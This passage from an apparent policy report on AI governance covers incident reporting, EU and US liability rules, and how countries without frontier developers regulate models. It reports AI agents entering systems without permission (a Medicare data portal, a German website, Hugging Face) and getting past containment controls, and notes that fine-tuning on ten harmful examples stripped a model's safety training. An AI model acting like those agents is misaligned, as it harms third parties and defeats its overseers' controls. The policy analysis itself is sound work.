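A tight reporting deadline would have had a limited effect, because 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. If the company had told Services Australia five days after recording it on 12 August, the agency would still have waited 59 days. Deadlines that start at discovery also give companies a reason not to review their old logs, since the deadline never applies if they don't find a breach. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching. A better law would also require companies to monitor agents as they work, and to search past runs promptly once a similar incident comes to light.

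Voluntary investigations can leave gaps too. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The Medicare breach happened a week before that period began.

Australia was also slow to respond. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. But it also found that the government's procedures, though well tested against malicious hackers, weren't designed to recognise this kind of incident. An email about a "security vulnerability" in a public inbox looked like an ordinary bug report. The review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as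 well as agents' cyber incidents. Ministers now plan to require reports of AI security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

### Near misses and small incidents

The Medicare breach did little direct damage, so most reporting laws would treat it as minor. It looks more serious next to the Hugging Face attack and an incident in May, when OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. In about three months, agents from one company had entered systems without permission three times.

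Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Neither law requires reports of near misses or lets anyone escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Schwab and colleagues attribute these findings to a comparison of the two laws by Gomez and colleagues (2026), and found the same gaps across the jurisdictions they mapped themselves.

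Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters, and pooling reports of them reveals trends that no single company can see. Suppose five developers each average two harmless containment failures a year, and one year each has four. A developer with only its own figures couldn't conclude much, because chance alone would produce four or more failures in about 14 percent of years. A regulator with all five reports would see 20 failures instead of the expected 10, and a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 300 years. The regulator would have good reason to suspect that something about the new models had changed.

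Developers could fairly object that agents attempt forbidden actions all the time and that most attempts fail harmlessly. If developers had to report every blocked command, the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. A workable definition might cover only cases in which an agent got past a control meant to stop it or reached a system it was not meant to use. This would include the Medicare breach, which meets both tests, and exclude attempts that an agent abandoned after being blocked.

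Companies also fear that a candid report will end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper. Aviation regulators faced the same problem. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The programme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and an AI version would need similar limits so that a company couldn't use a confidential report to escape responsibility for harm.

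OpenAI announced in September that it was writing its own framework for reporting misalignment incidents during training, evaluation and deployment, according to Fortune. A voluntary framework could produce useful definitions, but the company would decide what to include and could stop publishing at any time.

California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Legislators could require that summary to also list each containment failure, with the model version, the control that failed and how long the developer took to notice.

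## Duties and liability along the supply chain

Incident reports help regulators work out what went wrong, but they don't determine who compensates an injured patient. That depends partly on who was responsible for preventing the harm. The EU AI Act divides this responsibility among the developer, the firms that build on its model and the organisations that use the resulting systems.

### What a developer must pass on

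In the triage example, the California company gives the Munich firm the shorter documentation. Under Article 53, this documentation must also help the firm meet its own legal duties. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, design, size and licence, and the type and origin of its training data.

The company has to document the results of its adversarial testing for the AI Office, but not for its customers. Suppose its testers found that the model often underrates chest pain when a patient describes it vaguely. The company would arguably have to tell the Munich firm about this limitation, but it could do so in one general sentence, and Article 53 gives the firm no right to see the tests.

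Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires a firm that sells a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, including model developers, about the information and technical access it needs. This duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, but even then, a small firm may struggle to get good terms from a frontier developer with thousands of other customers.

### When a customer becomes a provider

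Article 25 also makes another organisation the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An organisation could easily do the last by accident. If the hospital in Lyon licensed a chatbot for writing letters and its staff began using it to rank emergency patients, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the required testing and documentation.

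The chatbot's original provider would then have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its product. Vendors therefore have good reason to write "not for medical use" into their terms, even if they suspect some hospitals will ignore it.

Separate rules cover firms that modify the underlying model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are not binding law, a firm becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into training the original. Suppose the California company's model has 400 billion parameters and took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, like the example used earlier for the EU's thresholds. One third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. If the Munich firm trains the model further on 10 billion tokens of hospital records, it uses about

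6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^22 operations

This is less than 0.1 percent of the original compute, and the firm would need 500 times as much text to reach one third. If a firm doesn't know the original compute, it uses one third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model.

The one-third rule sensibly keeps ordinary fine-tuning from turning thousands of small firms into model providers. However, compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. In 2023, researchers undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. A firm that did the same to a systemic-risk model would use far less than a third of the original training compute, so it wouldn't have to evaluate the modified model under Article 55.

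### Negligence, strict liability and joint liability

Regulators can fine companies that neglect these duties, but the fines don't go to the victims. A patient who wants compensation usually has to claim it from somebody, in court if necessary.

Under *negligence*, the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A hospital that gave its triage nurse ten seconds per patient might be negligent. Under *strict liability*, it doesn't matter how careful the defendant was. In many places, for example, a tiger's owner must compensate anyone the animal hurts (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). Product liability is usually a milder form of strict liability, in which the victim must show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless.

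More than one defendant can be liable for the same harm. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and it is then up to whoever paid to recover the others' shares. If one defendant is bankrupt, the others bear its share. Where liability is only *several*, each defendant pays its own share and the victim bears the bankrupt defendant's share.

### Europe's new product liability rules

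The EU's main liability rules for AI are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can make an old product count as new.

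The directive ends a long dispute by classifying software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computer or on a developer's servers, and AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and even a long list of warnings doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

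Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter a great deal for AI, because models often fail in ways that surprise experts. But the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the developer knew, so each published red-teaming study makes the defence a little harder to use. Member states can remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

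Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For AI this could be close to impossible without the developer's records. The directive therefore makes a defendant disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. It must presume that the product is defective in any of these cases:

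- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

A broader presumption applies in complicated cases. If proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A patient would not have to explain how the model works. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

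The second presumption connects the directive to the AI Act. For example, a high-risk system that lacks the logging the Act requires counts as defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. When the EU postponed the high-risk rules, it also postponed some of the help this presumption would have given injured people in court.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the Munich firm built its tool on a model that a university had published for free, the firm, not the university, would be liable for the model's defects. A developer loses this exemption if it charges for the software, or asks for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. The exemption is less clear when a company gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service. The directive covers products that a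 company supplies free of charge in the course of business, so a court could well decide that it covers this model.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Under the Product Liability Directive, only people can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear any losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable under the directive if the agent injures somebody, but not if it only loses their money.

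In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have covered more kinds of harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, officially because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. A job applicant rejected by biased software must therefore rely on national law and existing anti-discrimination rules, without the help with evidence that the proposal would have provided.

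The Product Liability Directive also leaves a gap for harm during testing. It exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and it doesn't compensate companies. A claim by Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test of an unreleased model, would fail for both reasons. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Jahangir for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm.

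Members of the European Parliament debated the issue in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for a liability act that covers testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. The AI Act doesn't give victims compensation, so enforcing it fully would still leave these gaps, although it is reasonable to want to see how existing rules work before adding more.

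### What American legislators propose

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI. Victims sue under state law, and courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI, but that was an early ruling in one case. The law is even less certain for agents. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a suit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

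The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI software counts as a product by defining AI systems as products under federal law. Victims could sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer that substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it could be liable as if it were the developer. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability.

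The SAFE AI Act draft imposes liability for models' unintended actions against third parties. This suits an agent that breaks into another company's servers, because the servers' owner never agreed to any terms with the developer. It fits mistaken advice less well. If a triage tool ranks a patient too low, the developer could argue that the model took no action against the patient and only gave the nurse bad information.

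Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026, also focuses on agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, is broader. It would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

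Officials can also enforce a duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators in the Senate talks of September 2026 considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary could then act before anyone was hurt. This power would not help victims unless the law also let them sue.

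Campaigners want the states to act as well. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model product liability bill that treats a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its AI model unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. The Munich firm's extra training probably wouldn't fall under this exception, since the California company licensed the model for such uses. A second model bill from the institute would impose strict liability for catastrophic harms, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or even a defect. They would have six years from discovering the injury to sue, and developers couldn't use contracts to make others cover their losses. Neither bill has legal force unless a state legislature adopts it.

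### Safe harbours for developers

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Lawyers call this a safe harbour too, though it protects the company rather than outside researchers.

Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers a conditional shield from liability in return for publishing information about their models. The shield was meant for products that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. The reasoning is that a doctor who knows a tool's limits can decide when to trust it, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that knowing the limits is not enough for a doctor to do this reliably.

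An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would qualify if it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. Because this would still protect careless developers, one that carelessly caused serious injuries to 99 people could face lawsuits that the bill would block if it had injured 100. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), developers could also meet the bill's safety requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

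In April, OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, which includes a conditional shield from liability. In its June blueprint for federal law, it backed liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". These positions may be compatible, because the Illinois shield isn't a blanket one. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises the blueprint for stating liability as a single principle and never defining "severe risk". Stanciuc reports that later in the year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

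A safe harbour for passing an audit would be risky while developers choose their own auditors. A favourable report would bring the developer immunity as well as good publicity, which would increase the pressure on auditors to be lenient. California's SB 813 avoids this because an audit doesn't settle the case, so a judge can still ask whether the auditor examined the part of the model that failed.

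Medical device makers in the United States can get stronger protection from lawsuits. When the Food and Drug Administration gives a device full premarket approval, federal law bars most state lawsuits over its design. The rationale is that juries shouldn't second-guess expert officials who have already weighed the risks. This argument is more persuasive when a government agency has examined the product in detail than when a private firm has checked that a developer followed its own plan. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through lighter procedures, which generally don't bar such suits.

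### Japan

Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, which excludes software by itself. If triage software built into a monitor misclassified a patient, the monitor's manufacturer could be strictly liable. The patient would have to prove negligence if the hospital had downloaded the same software.

When AI is used in medicine, a doctor or a hospital is likely to be held responsible. Japan's health ministry stated in 2018 that doctors remain responsible for the final decision when they use AI to support a diagnosis. The rule is simple, but it gives software firms less reason to improve their products than the EU's new rules do.

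### The triage case

Suppose the patient with the heart attack survives but needs long-term care, and treatment and lost earnings come to €900,000. The Munich firm sold the tool in 2028 and has since become insolvent. If it can pay its creditors only 5 cents per euro owed, a claim against it is worth €45,000. Its insurance might cover more. EU law requires makers of medical devices to arrange enough financial cover for their potential liability, but doesn't set an amount.

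The patient can also sue the California company under the Product Liability Directive, as the manufacturer of a defective component. They would have to prove that the model was defective and made the tool defective, or show that this is likely if the court accepts that full proof would be too difficult. An expert could test this by giving the patient's notes to the original model, without the Munich firm's extra training. If the original underrates the patient in 70 of 100 runs, the model is probably at fault, but if it does so in only 3, the extra training is the more likely cause and the company has a good defence. If the company refused to hand over relevant test results, the court would presume a defect.

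Under the directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, so the company would owe the patient the same amount even if the nurse should have noticed.

The hospital is a user of the tool, so its liability depends on national law. French courts hold public hospitals liable, even without fault, when the health products or equipment they use fail and cause harm. The EU's top court accepted this in 2011, in a case about a heated mattress that burned a patient. If French courts treat triage software like the mattress, the patient could recover the full €900,000 from a public hospital in Lyon by showing that the tool failed. In a country without such a rule, the patient would generally have to show that the hospital was careless, for example by never checking how well the tool worked on elderly patients.

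If the same thing happened in an American hospital, the patient could sue the hospital for negligence and would usually need a medical expert to explain what a competent hospital would have done. To win against the developer, the patient would have to prove either that the developer was negligent or that the model is a product and had a defect. American courts give claimants broad access to the other side's documents before trial. But the patient wouldn't have the EU's presumptions, so the case could fail if an expert found the documents inconclusive.

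The insolvency makes the rules on shared liability especially important. Suppose a court finds both the model and the tool defective and assigns 40 percent of the responsibility to the developer, 60 percent to the software firm and none to the hospital. The figures below exclude insurance and the small payment from the insolvency.

| Situation | Developer bears | Software firm bears | Patient bears |
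|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies solvent | €360,000 | €540,000 | €0 |
| Firm insolvent, joint and several liability (the EU and some US states) | €900,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Firm insolvent, several liability only (some other US states) | €360,000 | €0 | €540,000 |
| Both solvent, and the firm has promised to cover the developer's losses | €0 | €900,000 | €0 |
| Both solvent, the firm pays the patient, and a contract caps what it can recover from the developer at €100,000 | €100,000 | €800,000 | €0 |

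The last two rows show how contracts shift the loss between companies. A developer can require its customers to cover any claims against it (an *indemnity*), or it can cap what they may recover from it. In the EU, neither term can reduce what the patient receives, because the directive forbids contracts from limiting liability to an injured person. In the US, such terms generally don't bind a patient who never agreed to them.

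An indemnity protects the developer only if the company that gave it can pay. If the Munich firm were insolvent, the developer would pay the full €900,000 under joint and several liability, regardless of the contract. A careful developer would therefore require customers in medicine to carry insurance that also covers the developer.

Some legislators want to restrict these contracts because a large developer can impose them on small customers. The Future of Life Institute's model bills would void them. The EU, by contrast, protects small suppliers by letting a small software company and a larger manufacturer agree that the manufacturer won't pursue it for the cost of a defective component. Frontier developers are too big to use this rule.

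The American proposals would affect the patient differently. The AI LEAD Act would settle the argument about whether the tool is a product. The RISE Act could block the claim against the developer, leaving the patient with only the hospital to sue. The institute's strict liability bill wouldn't help because it covers only catastrophes, and a severe injury to one patient doesn't meet the legal definition.

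### Arguments about making developers pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For flaws in a widely used model, that is often the developer. If 2,000 firms that build on a model each had to spend €20,000 to work around a flaw, they would spend €40 million in total, whereas the developer might find and fix it once for €3 million.

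But some flaws are cheaper to fix further down the chain. Only the Munich firm knew that its records came mostly from younger patients, and it would have less reason to check them if the developer always paid. The EU deals with this by exempting a component maker when the design of the finished product caused the defect. When both are at fault, joint and several liability still makes the developer pay an insolvent customer's share. The developer, unlike the patient, chose to do business with that customer and could have asked for proof of insurance, so this is less unfair than it can seem.

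Supporters of liability also expect insurers to check models for safety and charge less to developers whose models are safer. This works well for harms that occur independently. If 10,000 hospitals produce ten unrelated €900,000 claims a year, an insurer can plan on paying about €9 million annually. A flaw in a shared model might produce no claims for decades and then 1,000 in one year. If that happened once a century, the average would still be €9 million a year, but the insurer would need €900 million available when the flaw appeared. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance and pool part of the risk, while limiting their total liability.

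The prospect of paying for a catastrophe should make developers more careful. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that American law already has a suitable rule. Courts impose strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain dangerous even when people take care. Porcaro thinks advanced AI qualifies because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim wouldn't have to prove what the developer should have done differently, which is often the hardest part of an AI case.

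Bankruptcy limits how well liability deters developers from taking large risks. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $50 million. Liability would therefore give it a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify on prevention. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that narrowly avoided becoming catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. Courts might struggle to estimate how close a case came to disaster. For the largest risks, governments would still need testing and the power to stop a release.

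Kahn warns that strict liability could also limit open-source AI. A developer that publishes a model's weights earns little from the people who download them and can't see what they do or fix their copies. If it had to pay for every harm, it would probably stop publishing. Small firms and researchers would then depend more on a few large companies. The EU's exemption for non-commercial software avoids much of this problem, and a victim can still sue a firm that builds the model into a product. In the triage case, however, that firm is insolvent, and if its tool had run on an exempt open model, the patient would have had no developer to sue.

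Kahn also suggests that strict liability could affect competition. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to sell the finished product itself. The California company might stop licensing its model to medical-software firms and launch its own triage tool. The patient could then sue a wealthy company, but hospitals would have fewer tools to choose from. Making the developer liable only for defects in the model, as the EU does, gives it less reason to take over its customers' business.

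## Countries that host no frontier developer

Australia, Britain and Kenya have to regulate frontier models that companies train abroad. Schwab and colleagues call such countries AI middle powers. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there. But by outside estimates, neither company has trained a model with the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California.

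### What twenty jurisdictions require

In June and July 2026, five researchers on the Schwab team searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU. They worked only from original texts. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with a danger specific to such AI, such as help building weapons of mass destruction. The team recorded a gap only after completing a search and showing the results to an outside expert.

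The 101 qualifying documents contain 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Only six of these, about 4 percent, are in binding law, compared with 22 percent of all mapped provisions. Ninety of the evaluation and verification provisions allow self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party; some of these allow either. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

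The counts are limited because the team built its categories partly from the EU AI Act, which made the EU likely to look the most complete. The team also counted sections of text, and a country can write many sections that require very little. The table groups the main countries by their approach to testing, following Schwab and colleagues, and adds pending bills.

| Approach | Where | Main measure on testing | Who has to comply |
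|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | EU | Article 55 of the AI Act | Developers of systemic-risk models |
| The state tests | UK, Japan, Canada | Testing by public institutes; Japan's purchasing rules | In Japan, companies that sell to the government |
| Published methods | Singapore, India | Guides and toolkits | Nobody |
| Borrowed authority | Australia, UAE | Rules for public agencies and supervised banks | Those agencies and banks |
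| Pending bills | Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria | Draft duties on developers | Nobody yet |

### South Korea's Article 30

South Korea is hard to place because Schwab and colleagues describe its law in two ways. They conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but they also list Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act among six binding provisions and count it as applying to the company that built the model. None of them read Korean fluently, so they relied on checked AI-assisted translations.

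The wording of the Act largely supports the first description. Article 30 lets the science ministry support voluntary testing and certification, and requires companies that provide high-impact AI to make an effort to get their systems verified or certified beforehand. This duty covers developers, because the Act's term "AI business operator" includes them. But a regulator would struggle to punish a company that made only a half-hearted effort. The duty also depends on what a system is used for, so a developer with a dangerous model and no high-impact product could ignore it.

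Article 32 is closer to the EU's rule. It covers AI systems trained with more compute than a threshold set by decree, currently 10^26 operations. Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of such a system throughout its life, monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The article doesn't require adversarial testing or any other specific method, though it would be hard to do this well without testing the model. The Act also names no catastrophic risks, so a company could focus on privacy and discrimination and barely look at hacking. The maximum fine is about $20,000, which gives a frontier developer little reason to do more.

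### Testing by the state, and methods nobody has to use

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties for private companies. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, it relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. The government's purchasing rules are stricter. A 2026 guideline gives ministries check sheets for the generative AI they buy, with one check before release and another after any major update to the model. These checks don't apply to companies that don't sell to the government.

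A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited guidance on screening telecoms suppliers for security risks, which never named its target. This suggests that non-binding measures are not always weak, but it is one person's account, and informal pressure probably works better on firms that deal with the ministry every year than on an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

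Canada is expanding its safety institute under its 2026 "AI for All" strategy, and its national research council has advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. Neither step requires developers to submit their models for evaluation. A Canadian expert told the Schwab team that the country's voluntary code has little effect because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. The expert didn't expect a general AI law, since the government's priority is commercialisation.

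Singapore's toolkits are more practical than most statutes, but the only firm commitment Schwab and colleagues found there is the government's promise to test frontier models. In India, a committee on AI in finance has proposed red-teaming and independent audits, but financial regulators have not yet turned these proposals into rules.

### Borrowed authority

Some governments that lack power over AI developers use their existing authority over the developers' customers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which supervises the country's banks, issued guidance in 2026 that calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the bank may have to find another supplier. In Dubai's financial free zone, the data protection commissioner accredits bodies that certify AI systems.

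Australia's financial supervisor reviewed banks, insurers and retirement funds in late 2025 and found that some depended too heavily on outside AI vendors. In May 2026, as worry about Anthropic's Mythos model spread, the supervisor threatened to act against firms that failed to control AI risks, according to Claims Journal (2026). New South Wales accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions. State agencies there must use its assessment framework, which covers whether an AI system deceives people, colludes with other systems or tries to preserve itself.

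These are good questions, but they should be put to the developer rather than its customers. A state agency that wants a chatbot for answering letters cannot find out whether its model would resist being shut down, so it will have to copy the developer's answer. A bank is in much the same position. Regulating developers through their customers works best for things a customer can check, such as how a supplier stores data or how quickly it repairs a flaw.

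### Four bills that have not passed

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose duties on developers. Chile's has been before its legislature since 2024 and contains four compulsory evaluation provisions. Two Chilean experts consulted by Schwab and colleagues expected it to go no further in its present form. One of them said that academics, companies and civil society groups had opposed the text at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it.

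Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Both countries would then need auditors who understand frontier models, and California and Illinois are already struggling to find enough of them. Brazil's main AI bill dates from 2023 and is still pending. Two rules already apply there, but neither covers model developers. One requires courts to have the impact assessments of their own AI audited, and the other is an electoral rule for people who distribute AI-made campaign material.

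South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, and the researchers found no provision in the country that met their test.

### Australia's six duties

Ed Husic, a former Australian industry minister, planned ten mandatory guardrails for AI, including risk-management plans, testing and third-party assessment. The government dropped them in December 2025 after objections from business, according to Region (2025), a Canberra news site. The government set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise existing regulators, which remained responsible for their own fields.

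Seven months later, Australia began writing rules again. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards in a speech that *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes as both appealing for frontier investment and signalling that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. A new office, created the same day, will design and legislate the standards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that the first proposals cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier models.

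A data centre of that size could train a model that reaches the EU's and California's computing thresholds. As rough assumptions, suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then 30 megawatts could run about 21,000 chips, which would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about two weeks and California's in about four and a half months. But conditions on training in Australia would not apply to a model that a company trains in the United States and sells in Australia.

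The plan of 10 November 2026 would cover those models too. It followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal, and it would put six duties on developers of the most advanced models that want to operate in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, companies would, among other things, have to:

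- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- assess the risks of their systems;
- disclose their safety and security frameworks on a continuing basis.

A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose significant penalties. The government has also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

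The plan is stricter on independent evaluation than the EU AI Act, which lets developers test their own models. Security controls during development are also valuable, since the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI. The government has promised penalties for companies that don't comply, but it still has to decide what happens when a company allows the evaluation and its model does badly. It also needs to define "most advanced" in a way that developers can apply before release.

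The six duties are a proposal, and the government had set no date for introducing the bill when it announced them, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The national standards are further along. Austrade, the government's trade agency, expects them to become law early in 2027, according to its *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*.

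A rule for deployers will take effect sooner. Neely explains that from 10 December 2026, organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect someone. Organisations can't escape this duty by having a person review the output, so the rule avoids the loophole that the word "solely" creates in the EU's data protection law. But it only requires disclosure and doesn't give anyone the right to contest the decision.

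### Britain's argument over a testing law

British ministers used to promise AI legislation. In mid-2025, the minister Feryal Clark answered a question about compulsory pre-release testing by saying that the government would bring forward an AI law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reproduces ministers' written answers. By October, ministers instead answered a similar question by saying that UK AISI already tested models in voluntary collaboration with developers, and had tested more than 30 since November 2023 (Parallel Parliament).

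In a Commons exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister told another MP that the government had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds then pointed out that UK AISI's work before release hadn't stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Both were right, since tests for hacking or weapons skills wouldn't reveal this problem and a law on illegal content suits it better. But even if UK AISI had foreseen the images, it couldn't have delayed the release.

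After the July incident in UK AISI's own tests, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law (eWeek, 2026, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). In September, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for UK AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). The government refused to back MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A parliamentary committee has also called for legislation.

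On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for". He argued that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and then, after a delay, in China, and that a British law that cut off the country's access to them would be counterproductive (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). He also rejected compulsory outside testing and said that Britain relies on oversight by sector (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

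Reynolds is right that no British law can slow research in California, but compulsory testing is a much smaller demand. If a developer made £400 million a year in profit in Britain and released four models a year, and each compulsory test cost it £5 million, complying would take 5 percent of that profit, whereas leaving Britain would forfeit all of it. Several developers already let UK AISI test their models for nothing in return, and the EU's testing duty hasn't driven the main American developers out of Europe.

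Delay is a more realistic danger. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in Britain and the United States because of uncertainty about EU rules. A frontier developer might likewise release its models in Britain last if testing there took weeks, and British companies would have to defend their networks with older models in the meantime. Ministers could limit the delay by accepting tests that a developer has already done with UK AISI or for another government.

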